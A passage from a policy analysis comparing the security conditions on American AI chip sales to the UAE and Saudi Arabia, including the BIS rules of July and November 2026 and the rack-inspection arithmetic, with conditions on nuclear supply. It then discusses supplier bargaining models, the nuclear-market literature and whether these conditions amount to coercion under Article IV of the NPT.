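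American operation of a site is a different kind of safeguard, because Microsoft or Oracle, as a company under American law, can see the customer list and cut off a customer. At its own sites, G42 runs most of the instruments used to monitor it, so American officials must rely on its reports or on someone who can check them.

### Counting racks

A physical count is the oldest of these checks. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so 35,000 chips fill about 486 racks. Suppose someone has removed five racks, or 360 chips, and left empty cabinets or dummies in their place.

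Inspectors could walk past all 486 racks in an hour, but a dummy might fool them. To check a rack properly, they need to open it and compare the serial numbers with the shipping records. If five racks are dummies and inspectors open *n* at random, the chance that they miss all five is roughly (1 − *n*/486)⁵. To get that chance below 5 percent, they must open about 219 racks, or 45 percent of the total, which takes 73 hours at 20 minutes a rack. Opening a tenth of the racks would give them only a 41 percent chance of finding at least one dummy.

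The number of racks inspectors must open depends on how many are missing. They would need to open 67 if 20 were missing and 462 if only one were. Counting racks would not reveal the theft of a few chips from each of many racks, but inspectors who opened even a handful would probably notice. Inspectors also need to choose the racks at random, because an operator who knows in advance which ones they will open can make sure that those are genuine.

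Suppose that nobody has removed anything, but a company in Singapore whose real owner is in Beijing rents 5,000 of the chips over the internet for three months. All 486 racks are in place, every serial number matches, and the location checks place every chip in Abu Dhabi. Only the customer records could reveal the problem, and only if someone had traced the company's ownership.

Until November 2026, renting computing power to Chinese customers over a network did not break the general export rules. BIS had taken the position in 2009 that a company providing computing power this way exports nothing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A ban on Chinese customers therefore had to be a condition of a particular license, and it could lapse when the buyer no longer needed one.

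### The July 2026 rule

In July 2026 the United States stopped requiring licenses for G42. A BIS rule effective on 10 July moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which includes many of America's closest allies. BIS cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its support in the war with Iran, and its own export controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the Emirati government and certain companies would receive AI chips "license-free." The phrase spread quickly in the press. Freifeld (2026) used it in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* but noted that companies needed approval. Other coverage was less careful, and Squire Patton Boggs objected in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* that the press had described controlled goods as license-free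 for the whole country, when each recipient needs approval by name.

The text of the rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, supports the lawyers. Joining group A:5 would normally have ended the license requirement for AI chips, but BIS wrote a provision to keep the requirement for the UAE unless the final recipient and every end user are on a list of approved names.

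| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Other sensitive goods, such as certain military items | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license | Can use a broad license exception | State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No license | Ordinary rules | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No license | Can use the same exception | No expiry date |
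| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor | License needed, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | Ordinary rules | Favorable review covers chips and servers |
| Any other company | License needed | Ordinary rules | May apply to join the list |

For G42, then, "license-free" is accurate until April 2027. For an Emirati bank or university it is wrong.

The approved buyers in the first row include the armed forces, whereas US nuclear agreements rule out military use.

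Joining the list is also easier than joining the 2024 data center program was. A company applies to BIS, and within 30 days the commerce secretary consults the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser and makes a decision. The 2024 program required four departments to agree unanimously.

G42 and Core42 are approved, but they will have to apply to stay on the list if they do not "become U.S. companies" by the April date. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) says the rule does not define the phrase. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Nuclear suppliers asked for control over what a buyer did with a plant, but no earlier condition had required the buyer to change nationality.

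### What the listed companies must still do

Being on the list ordinarily removes the need for a license, but listed companies still have several duties under the rule and the wider export regulations.

- **Keep the chips among approved users.** G42 cannot hand a rack to an unlisted Emirati company without a license, although the buyer on paper and any middleman may be unlisted. This restriction probably does not reach customers who only rent computing time.
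- **Avoid forbidden uses and users.** Approval does not override part 744 of the export regulations, which requires licenses for certain end uses, including some connected with weapons, and for recipients on US restricted lists.
- **Act on warning signs.** A company may not go ahead with a transaction when it knows of a violation, and in law "knowing" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable.
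- **Keep records.** The general retention period is five years. Companies that use the license exception for other sensitive goods must also meet its requirements for certifications and notices.
- **Settle their status.** G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027, which is 270 days after the rule took effect.

The rule does not require physical counts, location checks or regular reports on chips that go to listed companies. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, but that is far less than the continuous monitoring promised in November 2025. Just Security concludes that G42 can now buy chips "without the security conditions" that applied to earlier shipments.

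G42 still has a reason to keep its compliance system running. If it has to apply again in April, BIS will look at its "compliance capabilities and track record." Morgan Lewis also expects systems like G42's to shape what American officials want from other companies in the region. But G42 now runs the system in the hope of future supply rather than as a condition of supply, so American officials have less power to insist on any particular part of it.

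### The November 2026 rule

On 19 November 2026, a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed remote use of AI chips under export controls. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to stop buyers from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. The rule applies to data centers anywhere in the world.

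A company now needs a license to supply AI chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign customers. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Computing power is significant above 12 million units of BIS's performance score, or about 760 H100s. Because GB300s are faster, fewer of them are needed to reach the limit, less than 2.2 percent of the 35,000 chips that G42 could buy in 2025.

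Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two features that make the limit harder to avoid. An operator cannot stay below it by splitting a customer's work across several sites, because BIS counts data centers together if they are linked and share work. The control also covers later changes of use, so a company that buys chips for Emirati customers and takes on a large Chinese customer a year later needs a license at that point.

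The control applies in the UAE because BIS put it in part 744, which the July approvals do not override. G42, Microsoft and the other listed companies can still receive chips without a license for their ordinary business, but they need one if they sell more than the threshold amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The November rule restores, through a general regulation, part of the control that the July rule removed when it ended individual licenses.

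The rule restores license requirements for Country Group D:4, which includes Saudi Arabia. BIS had kept enforcing these requirements against Gulf buyers after it dropped the diffusion rule, so little changed for Humain, which needed a license for each large purchase before November and still does. The new control on remote use also applies to Humain, including to chips already in the country.

Any Gulf data center that was already selling significant computing power to Chinese companies has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license, or it may "face future export restrictions." Guidance issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) in May 2026 was less restrictive. It confirmed that chips for companies headquartered in China needed a license wherever those companies operated, but it applied to companies receiving the chips, not to those renting them.

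The rule leaves the investigating to sellers and operators, who must conduct "robust due diligence on their customers", including the customers' direct and indirect owners (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Checking ownership is the right approach for the Singapore company with an owner in Beijing. But the control depends on what the seller knows, so a well-hidden owner could still go undetected. The rule also does not cover a Chinese customer that rents less than the threshold amount.

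### What the buyers said

Emirati officials have praised the conditions more often than they have complained about them. In an article for Fox News, Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, compared the AI partnership to the 2009 nuclear agreement. He wrote that the agreement's "strict safeguards" had "enabled the UAE access" to American nuclear know-how. He presented inspection as the way to get a technology, much as his government had when it gave up enrichment.

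After the November 2025 approval, Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba spoke of "the confidence that underpins our collaboration" and described Emirati investment in American data centers as part of a long-term strategy (Al Otaiba, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, 2025). He welcomed the July 2026 rule as a continuation of "decades of deep and dependable UAE-US cooperation" (UAE Perspectives, *Ambassador Al Otaiba on the UAE's Landmark US Export Control Upgrade*, 2026).

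G42's actions are better evidence than the words of an ambassador who is seeking more chips and so has a reason to be polite. The company built much of its system before the 2025 approvals, calls it a "gold standard" (a phrase the UAE also uses for its nuclear agreement), and offers it to other countries as a model. It would have less reason to advertise the system if it only put up with inspection. G42 may also hope that strict rules will keep out rivals that cannot afford to comply.

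Just Security reports that by early summer 2026 Emirati leaders were showing growing frustration with the United States over promised chips that had still not arrived. Ziemba, writing after a visit to the Gulf in October 2025, thought that deals were stalling even more in Saudi Arabia than in the UAE.

Saudi companies have talked more about scale than about the terms of sale. In May 2026, Humain's executives described ambitious plans on a Saudi podcast but gave few specifics, and some people mocked them online. KAUST's conduct is more informative than Humain's publicity, because the university changed its own research review to satisfy an American license.

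### Chinese and other alternatives

Gulf buyers could turn to China for at least some of what they needed. In April 2026 Huawei's cloud business began offering access to AI models in nine more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Huawei has also installed about 300 of its large AI computing systems and announced a cluster of 500,000 processors for late 2026. Alvarez & Marsal uses these figures to argue that American companies will lose the Gulf market if Washington is too slow.

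The same paper contains evidence that Chinese chips are a weaker substitute than this suggests. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. Chinese companies probably would not risk using smuggled American chips if Chinese ones were as good and plentiful enough. Huawei's chips might satisfy a Gulf ministry that wants to run an existing model, but a company that wants to train the best models would lose a great deal by using them. G42 would also put its American approvals at risk.

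Renting from an American cloud company would spare a buyer most of the conditions, but a US order could cut off the buyer's access. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone the same day. Chips in Abu Dhabi running a locally stored model would have kept working. This helps explain why G42 wanted to own its hardware and was willing to accept closer monitoring to get it.

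Both countries have also pursued other options. MGX has invested more money in a data center near Paris connected with the French AI company Mistral, and the Saudi oil company Aramco has invested in the French quantum computing company Pasqal. G42 has built up computing capacity in the United States and bought from smaller American chip makers. None of these would soon replace large supplies from Nvidia.

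### Objections in the United States

The fullest criticism of the July rule appeared in Just Security three months before the November rule came out. The main concern was that Chinese companies would rent American chips in the Gulf, because the limits on remote access had been in licenses that no longer applied. The November rule addresses much of this concern, but it does not restore the licenses' other conditions. Officials will find it harder to detect a hidden customer if nobody has to send them regular reports.

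The critics also feared that AI models could be stolen. A company that hosts an advanced model in the Gulf has to store its weights there, and anyone who copied the weights would have the model. Licenses had let American officials demand particular protections. The July rule gives them less power to object if standards slip, even if, as supporters of the sales can argue, G42 already uses strong protections and American companies will run many of the sites.

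Critics also complained that the United States had received little in return. The administration points to the UAE's military help and its renewed promise of matching investment. These may be valuable, but they don't help the supplier learn what happens to the chips. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concession on relations with China or Russia. The planned change in G42's ownership might count as a concession, since it would give the US government more oversight of the company, but its value depends on what "U.S. company" turns out to mean.

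The critics also connected the sales to the Trump family's business. Before the November 2025 approvals, Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The timing does not prove that the purchase influenced the approvals, but it makes the secrecy of their terms more damaging, because outsiders cannot check whether the security conditions were as rigorous as the Commerce Department said.

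War has added a risk that no compliance system can remove. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in Bahrain and the UAE in 2026, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened the Abu Dhabi campus. According to calculations published in Just Security, a six-month delay, costlier construction and war insurance would probably make a data center in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States.

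They also doubted that Washington could keep treating the UAE better than Israel and Saudi Arabia, which would want the same status. Morgan Lewis, whose clients include companies that trade with the region, likewise expects the July rule to become the template for other Gulf countries. In nuclear trade, the UAE accepted strict terms and Saudi Arabia later got easier ones. For AI chips, the UAE has the easier terms, and Saudi Arabia has no equal-terms clause to invoke.

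## Why recipients accept or refuse

Saudi Arabia refused to give up uranium enrichment for an American nuclear agreement, but its state-backed company Humain bought American AI chips that came with security and reporting requirements. Whether a recipient accepts conditions therefore probably depends partly on the deal, not only on the country.

### A simple bargaining model

A recipient can weigh a condition by comparing the value of access (V), the burden of scrutiny (S) and the value of its best alternative (A). It accepts if V − S is greater than A. The burden of scrutiny includes inspectors' visits, lost secrets, limits on later use and trouble at home. The alternative might be to buy from another seller, build a plant at home or go without.

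Suppose an American reactor is worth 100 to a government, a reactor from a second supplier is worth 80, and burning gas instead is worth 30. These numbers are invented. Each condition in the table includes the ones above it.

| Condition | Cost to the recipient | Value left, first supplier | Value left, second supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the reactor only | 10 | 90 | 70 |
| Full-scope safeguards | 25 | 75 | 55 |
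| Additional Protocol | 35 | 65 | 45 |
| No enrichment or reprocessing | 60 | 40 | 20 |

If the first supplier is the only one, it can insist on everything, because 40 is still better than 30.

Now the second supplier enters and asks only to inspect the reactor, which makes its offer worth 70. The first supplier's offer is worth 40 with the enrichment ban, 65 with the Protocol and 75 with full-scope safeguards, so of these conditions it can demand only full-scope safeguards and still win the sale. If the second supplier then drops inspection altogether, its offer rises to 80, and the first can win only by inspecting nothing but the reactor. When suppliers compete this way, each can get only as much scrutiny as its product's advantage is worth, which here is 20 for the first supplier.

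The two suppliers could instead agree that both will require the Protocol. The recipient then chooses between offers worth 65 and 45, so it buys the better reactor and accepts the Protocol. But the second supplier could win the sale by breaking the agreement, since its reactor with light inspection is worth 70 to the recipient. An agreement among exporters is therefore hard to keep unless they care about the inspections themselves or can punish a member that undercuts the others.

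The recipient's bargaining position can also get worse after it buys. A country that has paid for a reactor and cannot get fuel has an idle plant and less money for gas, so the value of its alternative might fall from 30 to 10. The supplier could then add terms that the recipient would have refused at the start. India tried to protect itself against this at Tarapur by getting a promise of 30 years of fuel.

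India refused full-scope safeguards anyway. The model can explain this if we assume that India would have lost more from inspection of its unsafeguarded plants than it would have gained from the fuel. But a large enough S can explain any refusal, so the model is useful only where there is separate evidence of what the recipient stood to lose.

### Competition and collusion among suppliers

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), by the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe, tests the idea that competition among suppliers loosens the terms of sale. She argues that buyers play suppliers off against one another for better prices, better products and easier conditions. This works even without an open auction, because a seller negotiating alone knows that the buyer could go elsewhere. The great powers try to stop this by organizing suppliers into a cartel with common rules, which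 is easiest when one power dominates and hardest when several are bitter rivals.

Gheorghe identified the supplier of each of the world's 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants, using sources in eight languages and documents from twenty archives. She then compared sales with the spread of nuclear weapons. Seven of the ten states that ever acquired them did so between 1945 and 1974, when suppliers competed freely, and two more did so by 1990. From 1991 to 2014, North Korea acquired weapons and South Africa gave them up. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975, and suppliers then sold mostly reactors under safeguards.

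The pattern fits her theory, but it rests on three periods, and much else changed in 1975 and 1991. Two of the seven early cases, the United States and Britain, are not on her own list of countries whose weapons programs the market helped. She also set out to explain who gets the bomb, not who accepts inspection. Some of the examples are debatable too. The publisher's description in Woodslane's listing for her later book, *Market of Doom*, says Brazil and Iraq met "a coordinated wall of supplier discipline." The German sale to Brazil and the equipment that suppliers sold to Iraq fit that description poorly.

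Gheorghe calls the suppliers' group of 1975 to 1990 highly effective, but Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, says that the cartel broke up in 1977 and recovered only in the early 1990s. He finds that countries joined the NPT at half the usual rate in between. Both could be right about what they measured. Suppliers could stop selling the most sensitive plants without holding meetings, partly because the United States pressured particular buyers and sellers. But until the 1992 rule, buyers outside the NPT could still look for suppliers that required lighter inspection, so Verdier's account better fits the history of the conditions on ordinary sales.

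Neither fully explains why rival great powers would hold back together. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman took up that question in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), using a game-theoretic model and archival evidence. Maddux and Macdonald (2017) report in *Article Review Forum 68* that Coe and Vaynman combined two older theories, one that the NPT is a grand bargain most states freely accept and the other that it is a cartel the superpowers imposed. Coe and Vaynman argue that most states complied because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, and that the United States and the Soviet Union coerced the rest. The superpowers could do this only because there were few states to coerce. They also had to act together, or one could have gained from the other's restraint.

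*The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Gibbons, 2021) gives an example of such cooperation. In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union detected preparations for a nuclear test in the South African desert and told the United States, which pressed South Africa to stop.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in the same forum as Julia Macdonald, doubts that the superpowers were so consistent. He thinks Moscow cared mainly about keeping nuclear weapons from West Germany. The Soviet Union did not criticize India's 1974 nuclear test, because West Germany had already signed the NPT and a nuclear India might help balance China. Macdonald asks whether China would in future want to share the work of enforcement as the Soviet Union did.

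So far, buyers seem able to refuse the Additional Protocol and still find a nuclear supplier. Rebecca Davis Gibbons writes that the United States and its allies largely require the Protocol from their nuclear customers, but she finds little evidence that Russia and China do. Egypt arranged Russian and Chinese help for its El Dabaa plant while refusing the Protocol. Buyers have less room to bargain over full-scope safeguards, which all these suppliers have agreed to require.

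### Different terms for different states

Verdier also asks why great powers offer some countries more than others. An identical offer to everyone is easy to negotiate, but it has to be generous enough for the most reluctant country, so it gives the rest more than they need to accept. Separate deals avoid this but take more work. He concludes that the most efficient approach is a treaty for countries that give up little by joining, extra rewards or threats for those that give up more, and exclusion for those that would take too much to win over.

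His model starts with two hostile neighbors. If only one of them arms, it gains *z* in influence over the other, and *z* is larger the worse their rivalry. Building weapons costs *c*. The great powers offer a reward *a* for joining and threaten a punishment *d* for staying out. A country joins if

*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

With a rivalry of 10 and a weapons cost of 4, the reward and the punishment together must be worth at least 6. A defense guarantee worth 4 and a threatened loss of nuclear trade worth 2 would be enough. The comparison is the same as in the reactor example, with arming as the country's alternative.

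Threats and promises can work together. In the 1970s, South Korea announced that it would buy a reprocessing plant from France. It gave up the plant after the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for an American reactor already under construction and promised to keep American troops in South Korea.

Verdier tested the model on NPT ratifications by 157 countries, estimating how each factor changed the chance that a country still outside the treaty would ratify it in a given year. Being in a long-running rivalry lowered that chance by 41 percent. A superpower's defense guarantee raised it by 71 percent, except in Latin America, where members of the Rio Pact, a defense treaty with the United States, were slower to join. Richer and more populous countries were also slower, as one would expect if they could more easily build their own weapons. Countries were somewhat more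 likely to ratify when their neighbors had, but this result is statistically weak. The total number of members made no noticeable difference, which counts against the idea that states joined to conform.

The finding about defense guarantees is weaker than it looks, because the superpowers gave them mostly to allies, who might have joined anyway. The slow period from 1977 to 1991 is similarly hard to interpret, because many of the countries most eager to join had already done so by then, and the Cold War ended just as the suppliers' group revived.

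Joining the NPT also differs from accepting a condition of sale. A similar test would be hard to run on 123 agreements, because only two of the 26 in force fully ban enrichment and reprocessing. Verdier's reasoning may still help explain why Vietnam got softer terms than Jordan. But in his model each country considers only its own payoff, and the UAE's equal-terms clause is evidence that recipients also consider what their neighbors get.

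Gibbons's research comes closest to addressing inspection as a condition of sale. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), she asks why countries joined the NPT, agreed to extend it in 1995 and accepted the Additional Protocol. According to Craig, Amadae and colleagues (2024) in *Roundtable Review 15-35*, she ranks countries by how embedded they are in the American-led order and expects the United States to need only light diplomacy with the most embedded. Others may require intensive diplomacy, rewards or coercion. Her evidence comes from detailed case studies of Japan, Indonesia, Egypt, South Africa and Cuba.

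*Mixed Success in Promoting a New Safeguards Agreement* (Gibbons 2022) compares Japan, Indonesia and Egypt on the Additional Protocol. Of the three, only Egypt has refused one. According to the summary, it did so because of widespread anti-Americanism and a rejection of American leadership under President Hosni Mubarak. Egypt's own stated reason is Israel's nuclear weapons. The two explanations are compatible, since American tolerance of those weapons is a plausible source of resentment.

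Embeddedness fits Japan and Egypt well but fits South Korea poorly, since it is a close ally that refused to renounce enrichment. The explanation may also be circular, because a country that shares American preferences is by definition likely to do what Washington wants. Nicholas Miller, who reviewed the book, thinks Gibbons plays down coercion. But her approach accounts for the value of good relations with Washington, which a comparison of reactors alone would miss. Bell et al. (2023) count military and economic power, along with the civilian nuclear industry, as sources of American influence over other countries' nuclear choices. For Taiwan, and perhaps for the UAE, good relations with Washington were probably worth more than the reactor technology.

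### AI chips

Newer writing on AI suggests that chip suppliers have more leverage than reactor suppliers did. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods covered by the NSG, whereas many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, and all of these companies are in the United States or a few allied countries. In the bargaining model, this concentration lowers the value of the recipient's alternative. The same paper warns that the UAE and Saudi Arabia "could chafe" at limits on their access.

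*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a second chip designer adds little security if it uses the same factory, memory supplier or cloud platform as the first. The paper also predicts that leverage over such chokepoints will change with time. A cutoff does immediate harm because nobody can qualify a replacement quickly, but it gives the buyer a reason to start looking for one. India's Param supercomputer is an earlier example of such a replacement.

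Buyers that rent AI instead of owning chips are in a similar position. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI and produced all fifty top-ranked models. According to the paper, other countries may have to limit their technology ties with China, or buy what the supplier prefers, to keep their access. G42 had already limited its technology ties with China.

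Scrutiny may also burden chip buyers less at present because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, export controls do not themselves provide a way to check what buyers do with the chips. G42's willingness to accept today's monitoring is therefore weak evidence that it would accept devices that revealed what its customers were computing.

Smaller countries might do better by bargaining together. Kikuchi and Liu (2022) model two superpowers that compete to attract other countries into clubs, one making its offer first and the other responding. The other countries can form coalitions before they join, which changes how the superpowers behave. The simulations use data on competition between the United States and China, and make each country's choice depend on the others' choices. The Gulf states have so far bargained over chips separately, and the UAE got better terms in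 July 2026 than Saudi Arabia.

### Ten bargains compared

The table covers negotiations over both nuclear technology and AI chips. The law firm Steptoe wrote in August 2026 that Egypt and Türkiye both considered American nuclear technology, balked at a permanent ban on enrichment and turned to Russia, so the table lists them with Jordan.

| Recipient and condition | Another supplier | Terms changed after purchase | Neighbors treated alike | Open opposition at home | Response |
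|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: full-scope safeguards for Tarapur's fuel, 1980 | None certain until France in 1982 | Yes | Pakistan yes, China no | Yes, from the government | Refused |
| Euratom: US consent to reprocessing, 1978–1995 | Its own plants and the Soviet Union | Yes | Same law for all partners | Yes, mainly in France | Accepted after 17 years, with consent in advance |
| India: security terms for a Cray, 1987 | Japan, on coordinated terms | No | Similar rules for most countries | Some | Accepted softer terms |
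| UAE: enrichment ban and Protocol, 2009 | Yes | No | Promised in a clause | None visible | Accepted |
| Argentina and Brazil: Protocol for enrichment technology, 2011 | None likely to sell | No | Yes, with each other | Yes, in Brazil | Refused and got an exception |
| Taiwan: enrichment ban, 2014 | Few | New term at renewal | No, Japan could reprocess | None reported | Accepted |
| Jordan, Egypt and Türkiye: enrichment ban | Russia | No | Like the UAE, unlike Vietnam | Yes, from officials | Refused |
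| South Korea: enrichment ban, 2015 | Its own reactor industry | New term at renewal | No, Japan had wider consent | Yes | Refused the ban but accepted limits |
| Saudi Arabia: enrichment ban and Protocol, to 2026 | China, France, Russia and South Korea | No | Yes, the UAE had accepted both | None visible | Refused both |
| G42 and Humain: chip security terms, 2025 | China, with weaker chips | Licenses began between purchases | Apparently, until July 2026 | None visible | Accepted |

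Refusal correlates most closely with having another supplier. Of the recipients that refused, Jordan, Egypt, Türkiye and Saudi Arabia could buy elsewhere, and South Korea could build its own reactors. Taiwan, G42 and Humain had poor alternatives and accepted. The UAE is the clear exception, since it accepted even though it could have bought from a less demanding seller. Argentina and Brazil refused without having another supplier, but they lost little because nobody was likely to sell them enrichment technology anyway.

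Changing the terms after a purchase led to a long dispute in both cases, but there are only two, and Euratom eventually accepted. Unequal treatment seems to produce complaints more reliably than refusals. Taiwan accepted less favorable terms than Japan's, while Saudi Arabia refused terms that the UAE had accepted. The effect of domestic opposition is the hardest to judge. Opposition was loud in South Korea and Brazil, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which both allow little public dissent, gave opposite answers.

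A recipient's answer may depend more on what it wanted to keep than on any of these four features. The UAE planned to buy its fuel abroad, Saudi Arabia wanted to enrich uranium, and India had a weapons option to protect. The UAE's policy paper, Saudi ministers' speeches and India's 1974 test are evidence of what each country wanted, independent of whether it accepted or refused inspection.

These cases don't show that any one feature caused a refusal, because ten rows are too few to separate four features that often occur together, and some rows combine several countries. The sample also depends on which governments sought an agreement. A government that dislikes American terms may go straight to Russia and never appear as a refusal, while one that has already adopted the policy may ask for an agreement first. The United States chose whom to press, too, and it asked less of Vietnam than of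 Jordan. If suppliers mostly propose what they expect recipients to accept, acceptances will be more common than if every buyer faced the same demand.

### What officials said and what they chose

Indian officials described intrusive conditions as a matter of sovereignty. They refused full-scope safeguards on those grounds, even though this set back their reactor program considerably, but they accepted some intrusive conditions to get a weather computer. India was evidently willing to give up a little sovereignty, depending on what inspectors might see.

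Jordan's stated objection to rules for one region meant giving up an American agreement. South Africa lost nothing by objecting to a requirement for the Additional Protocol, because it already had one. Its objection may still have been sincere, but it is weaker evidence of how South Africa would have acted with something to lose.

Votes at international conferences are similarly uncertain evidence of how governments view inspection. The 1995 NPT conference that endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply also extended the treaty indefinitely. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of that conference, says the American delegation "outmanoeuvred" a large majority of states to get the extension. According to S. M. Amadae's summary of Gibbons's account, Washington persuaded South Africa not to support Indonesia's demands on disarmament, which split the non-aligned countries. Governments'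 earlier decisions to accept full-scope safeguards at home are better evidence than the vote.

Saudi threats to buy elsewhere are harder to assess. A week after the nuclear agreement was announced, a commentator close to the royal court wrote in The Washington Post that "if the US pushes too hard, Saudi Arabia could partner with China instead." Steptoe thinks this is likely if the agreement collapses. But for years Saudi Arabia had a Chinese bidder for its first reactors and did not buy from it. It may have been waiting for better American terms, or have valued its wider relationship with Washington too much to buy from China. In either case, the Chinese offer helped Saudi Arabia in the negotiations even without a sale.

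## Whether the conditions are coercive

Eleven weeks before Saudi Arabia signed its nuclear agreement with the United States, its delegate told the 2026 NPT review conference that extra obligations on states already complying with the treaty "constitute a violation of the provisions of the Treaty." The wording comes from the United Nations' *(Main Committee II) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting on 4 May. Many other governments made similar complaints. None of them set out a full argument that suppliers coerce their customers, but such an argument would need three premises:

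1. A proposal coerces a recipient if refusing it leaves the recipient below its proper baseline.
2. NPT members that accept full-scope safeguards have a right to peaceful nuclear technology.
3. Suppliers jointly withhold that technology unless the recipient accepts more scrutiny than the treaty requires.

If all three are true of the same sale, the supplier is making a threat, whatever it calls the proposal.

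### Threats and offers

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of the difference between threats and offers in his essay "Coercion" (1969). A threat makes refusal worse for the recipient than the normal and expected course of events, while an offer makes acceptance better. Nozick saw that "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what morality requires. In his example, an owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

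Alan Wertheimer, in *Coercion* (1987), studied how courts handle contracts, confessions and plea bargains made under pressure. He concluded that a proposal is coercive only if it is wrongful, usually because it leaves the recipient with less than the recipient has a right to, and the recipient has no reasonable alternative to accepting. A hard bargain over something the seller is free to keep is not coercive, and neither is a wrongful demand that the recipient can easily refuse. If Wertheimer is right, critics who call the suppliers coercive must show that buyers had no reasonable alternative. Jordan rejected the enrichment ban that the United States asked for and signed a reactor deal with Russia, so the request did not coerce Jordan, even if Washington was wrong to make it.

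The invented buyer from earlier values a reactor at 100 and burning gas at 30. Full-scope safeguards reduce the reactor's value to 75, and adding the Protocol reduces it to 65. The only supplier insists on the Protocol, so the buyer gets 65 if it accepts and 30 if it refuses. If nobody owes the buyer a reactor, its baseline is 30 and the proposal is an offer. If the NPT gives it a right to the reactor under full-scope safeguards alone, its baseline is 75, and it ends up worse off whether it accepts or refuses. The dispute about coercion is therefore largely about what Article IV of the NPT entitles buyers to.

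### The promise in Article IV

Indonesia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement in *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), called for an end to "any restrictions or limitations" on nuclear transfers to NPT members with full-scope safeguards. The movement regards such limits as contrary to the treaty's "letter and spirit". In a companion statement on peaceful uses, it called Article IV part of the treaty's "grand bargain" and claimed a sovereign right to the full fuel cycle. Egypt said that any attempt to make the Additional Protocol mandatory would clearly violate the treaty.

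The wording of Article IV supports them only partly. Under paragraph 1, nothing in the treaty affects the parties' right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Building an enrichment plant under safeguards therefore doesn't break the NPT, but a member's freedom to build one doesn't oblige anyone to sell it one.

Paragraph 2 creates a duty, because the parties "undertake to facilitate" the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. But it specifies no item, seller or price, and "possible" leaves room for judgment. A supplier would probably be in breach if it refused all nuclear trade with a compliant member because it disliked the member's government, but probably not if it sold reactors and withheld its enrichment technology.

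The non-aligned states have a better argument, which is that access was part of a bargain. If they were promised access in return for giving up the bomb and accepting safeguards, a supplier that later asks for the Protocol too is adding a condition after they have kept their side. In its *EU Statement* (2026), the European Union answers that full-scope safeguards and the Protocol together are now the verification standard under Article III. This is weak as a statement of law, because the Protocol is a separate agreement that states sign by choice. But a state's freedom to stay out of the Protocol does not oblige a supplier to sell to it.

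The suppliers' replies at the conference were mostly about trade. The American delegate rejected "the fallacy that export controls hinder access to peaceful nuclear technology" and said that strong controls build the confidence that trade needs. New Zealand said that claims that controls hold back development were unfounded. Tropepi (2026), speaking for the Nuclear Suppliers Group in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, argued that the group's voluntary guidelines help countries exercise the Article IV right by making trade predictable.

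The American reply may be right about trade as a whole, because few governments could defend exporting reactors without any inspection. But healthy trade overall is little help to a state that the controls have stopped from buying a particular plant. The reply also does not address whether the treaty permits the extra conditions.

Two large suppliers sided with the buyers. Russia said in *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov* that the treaty does not limit the fuel cycle or the level of enrichment, and requires only safeguards and no diversion to weapons. China opposed export controls that serve geopolitical ends in *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China* (Shen, 2026). Both countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and joined the consensus for its 2011 limits on enrichment technology. Russia also listed more than 20 reactors it was building abroad, so it had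 a commercial reason to side with the buyers.

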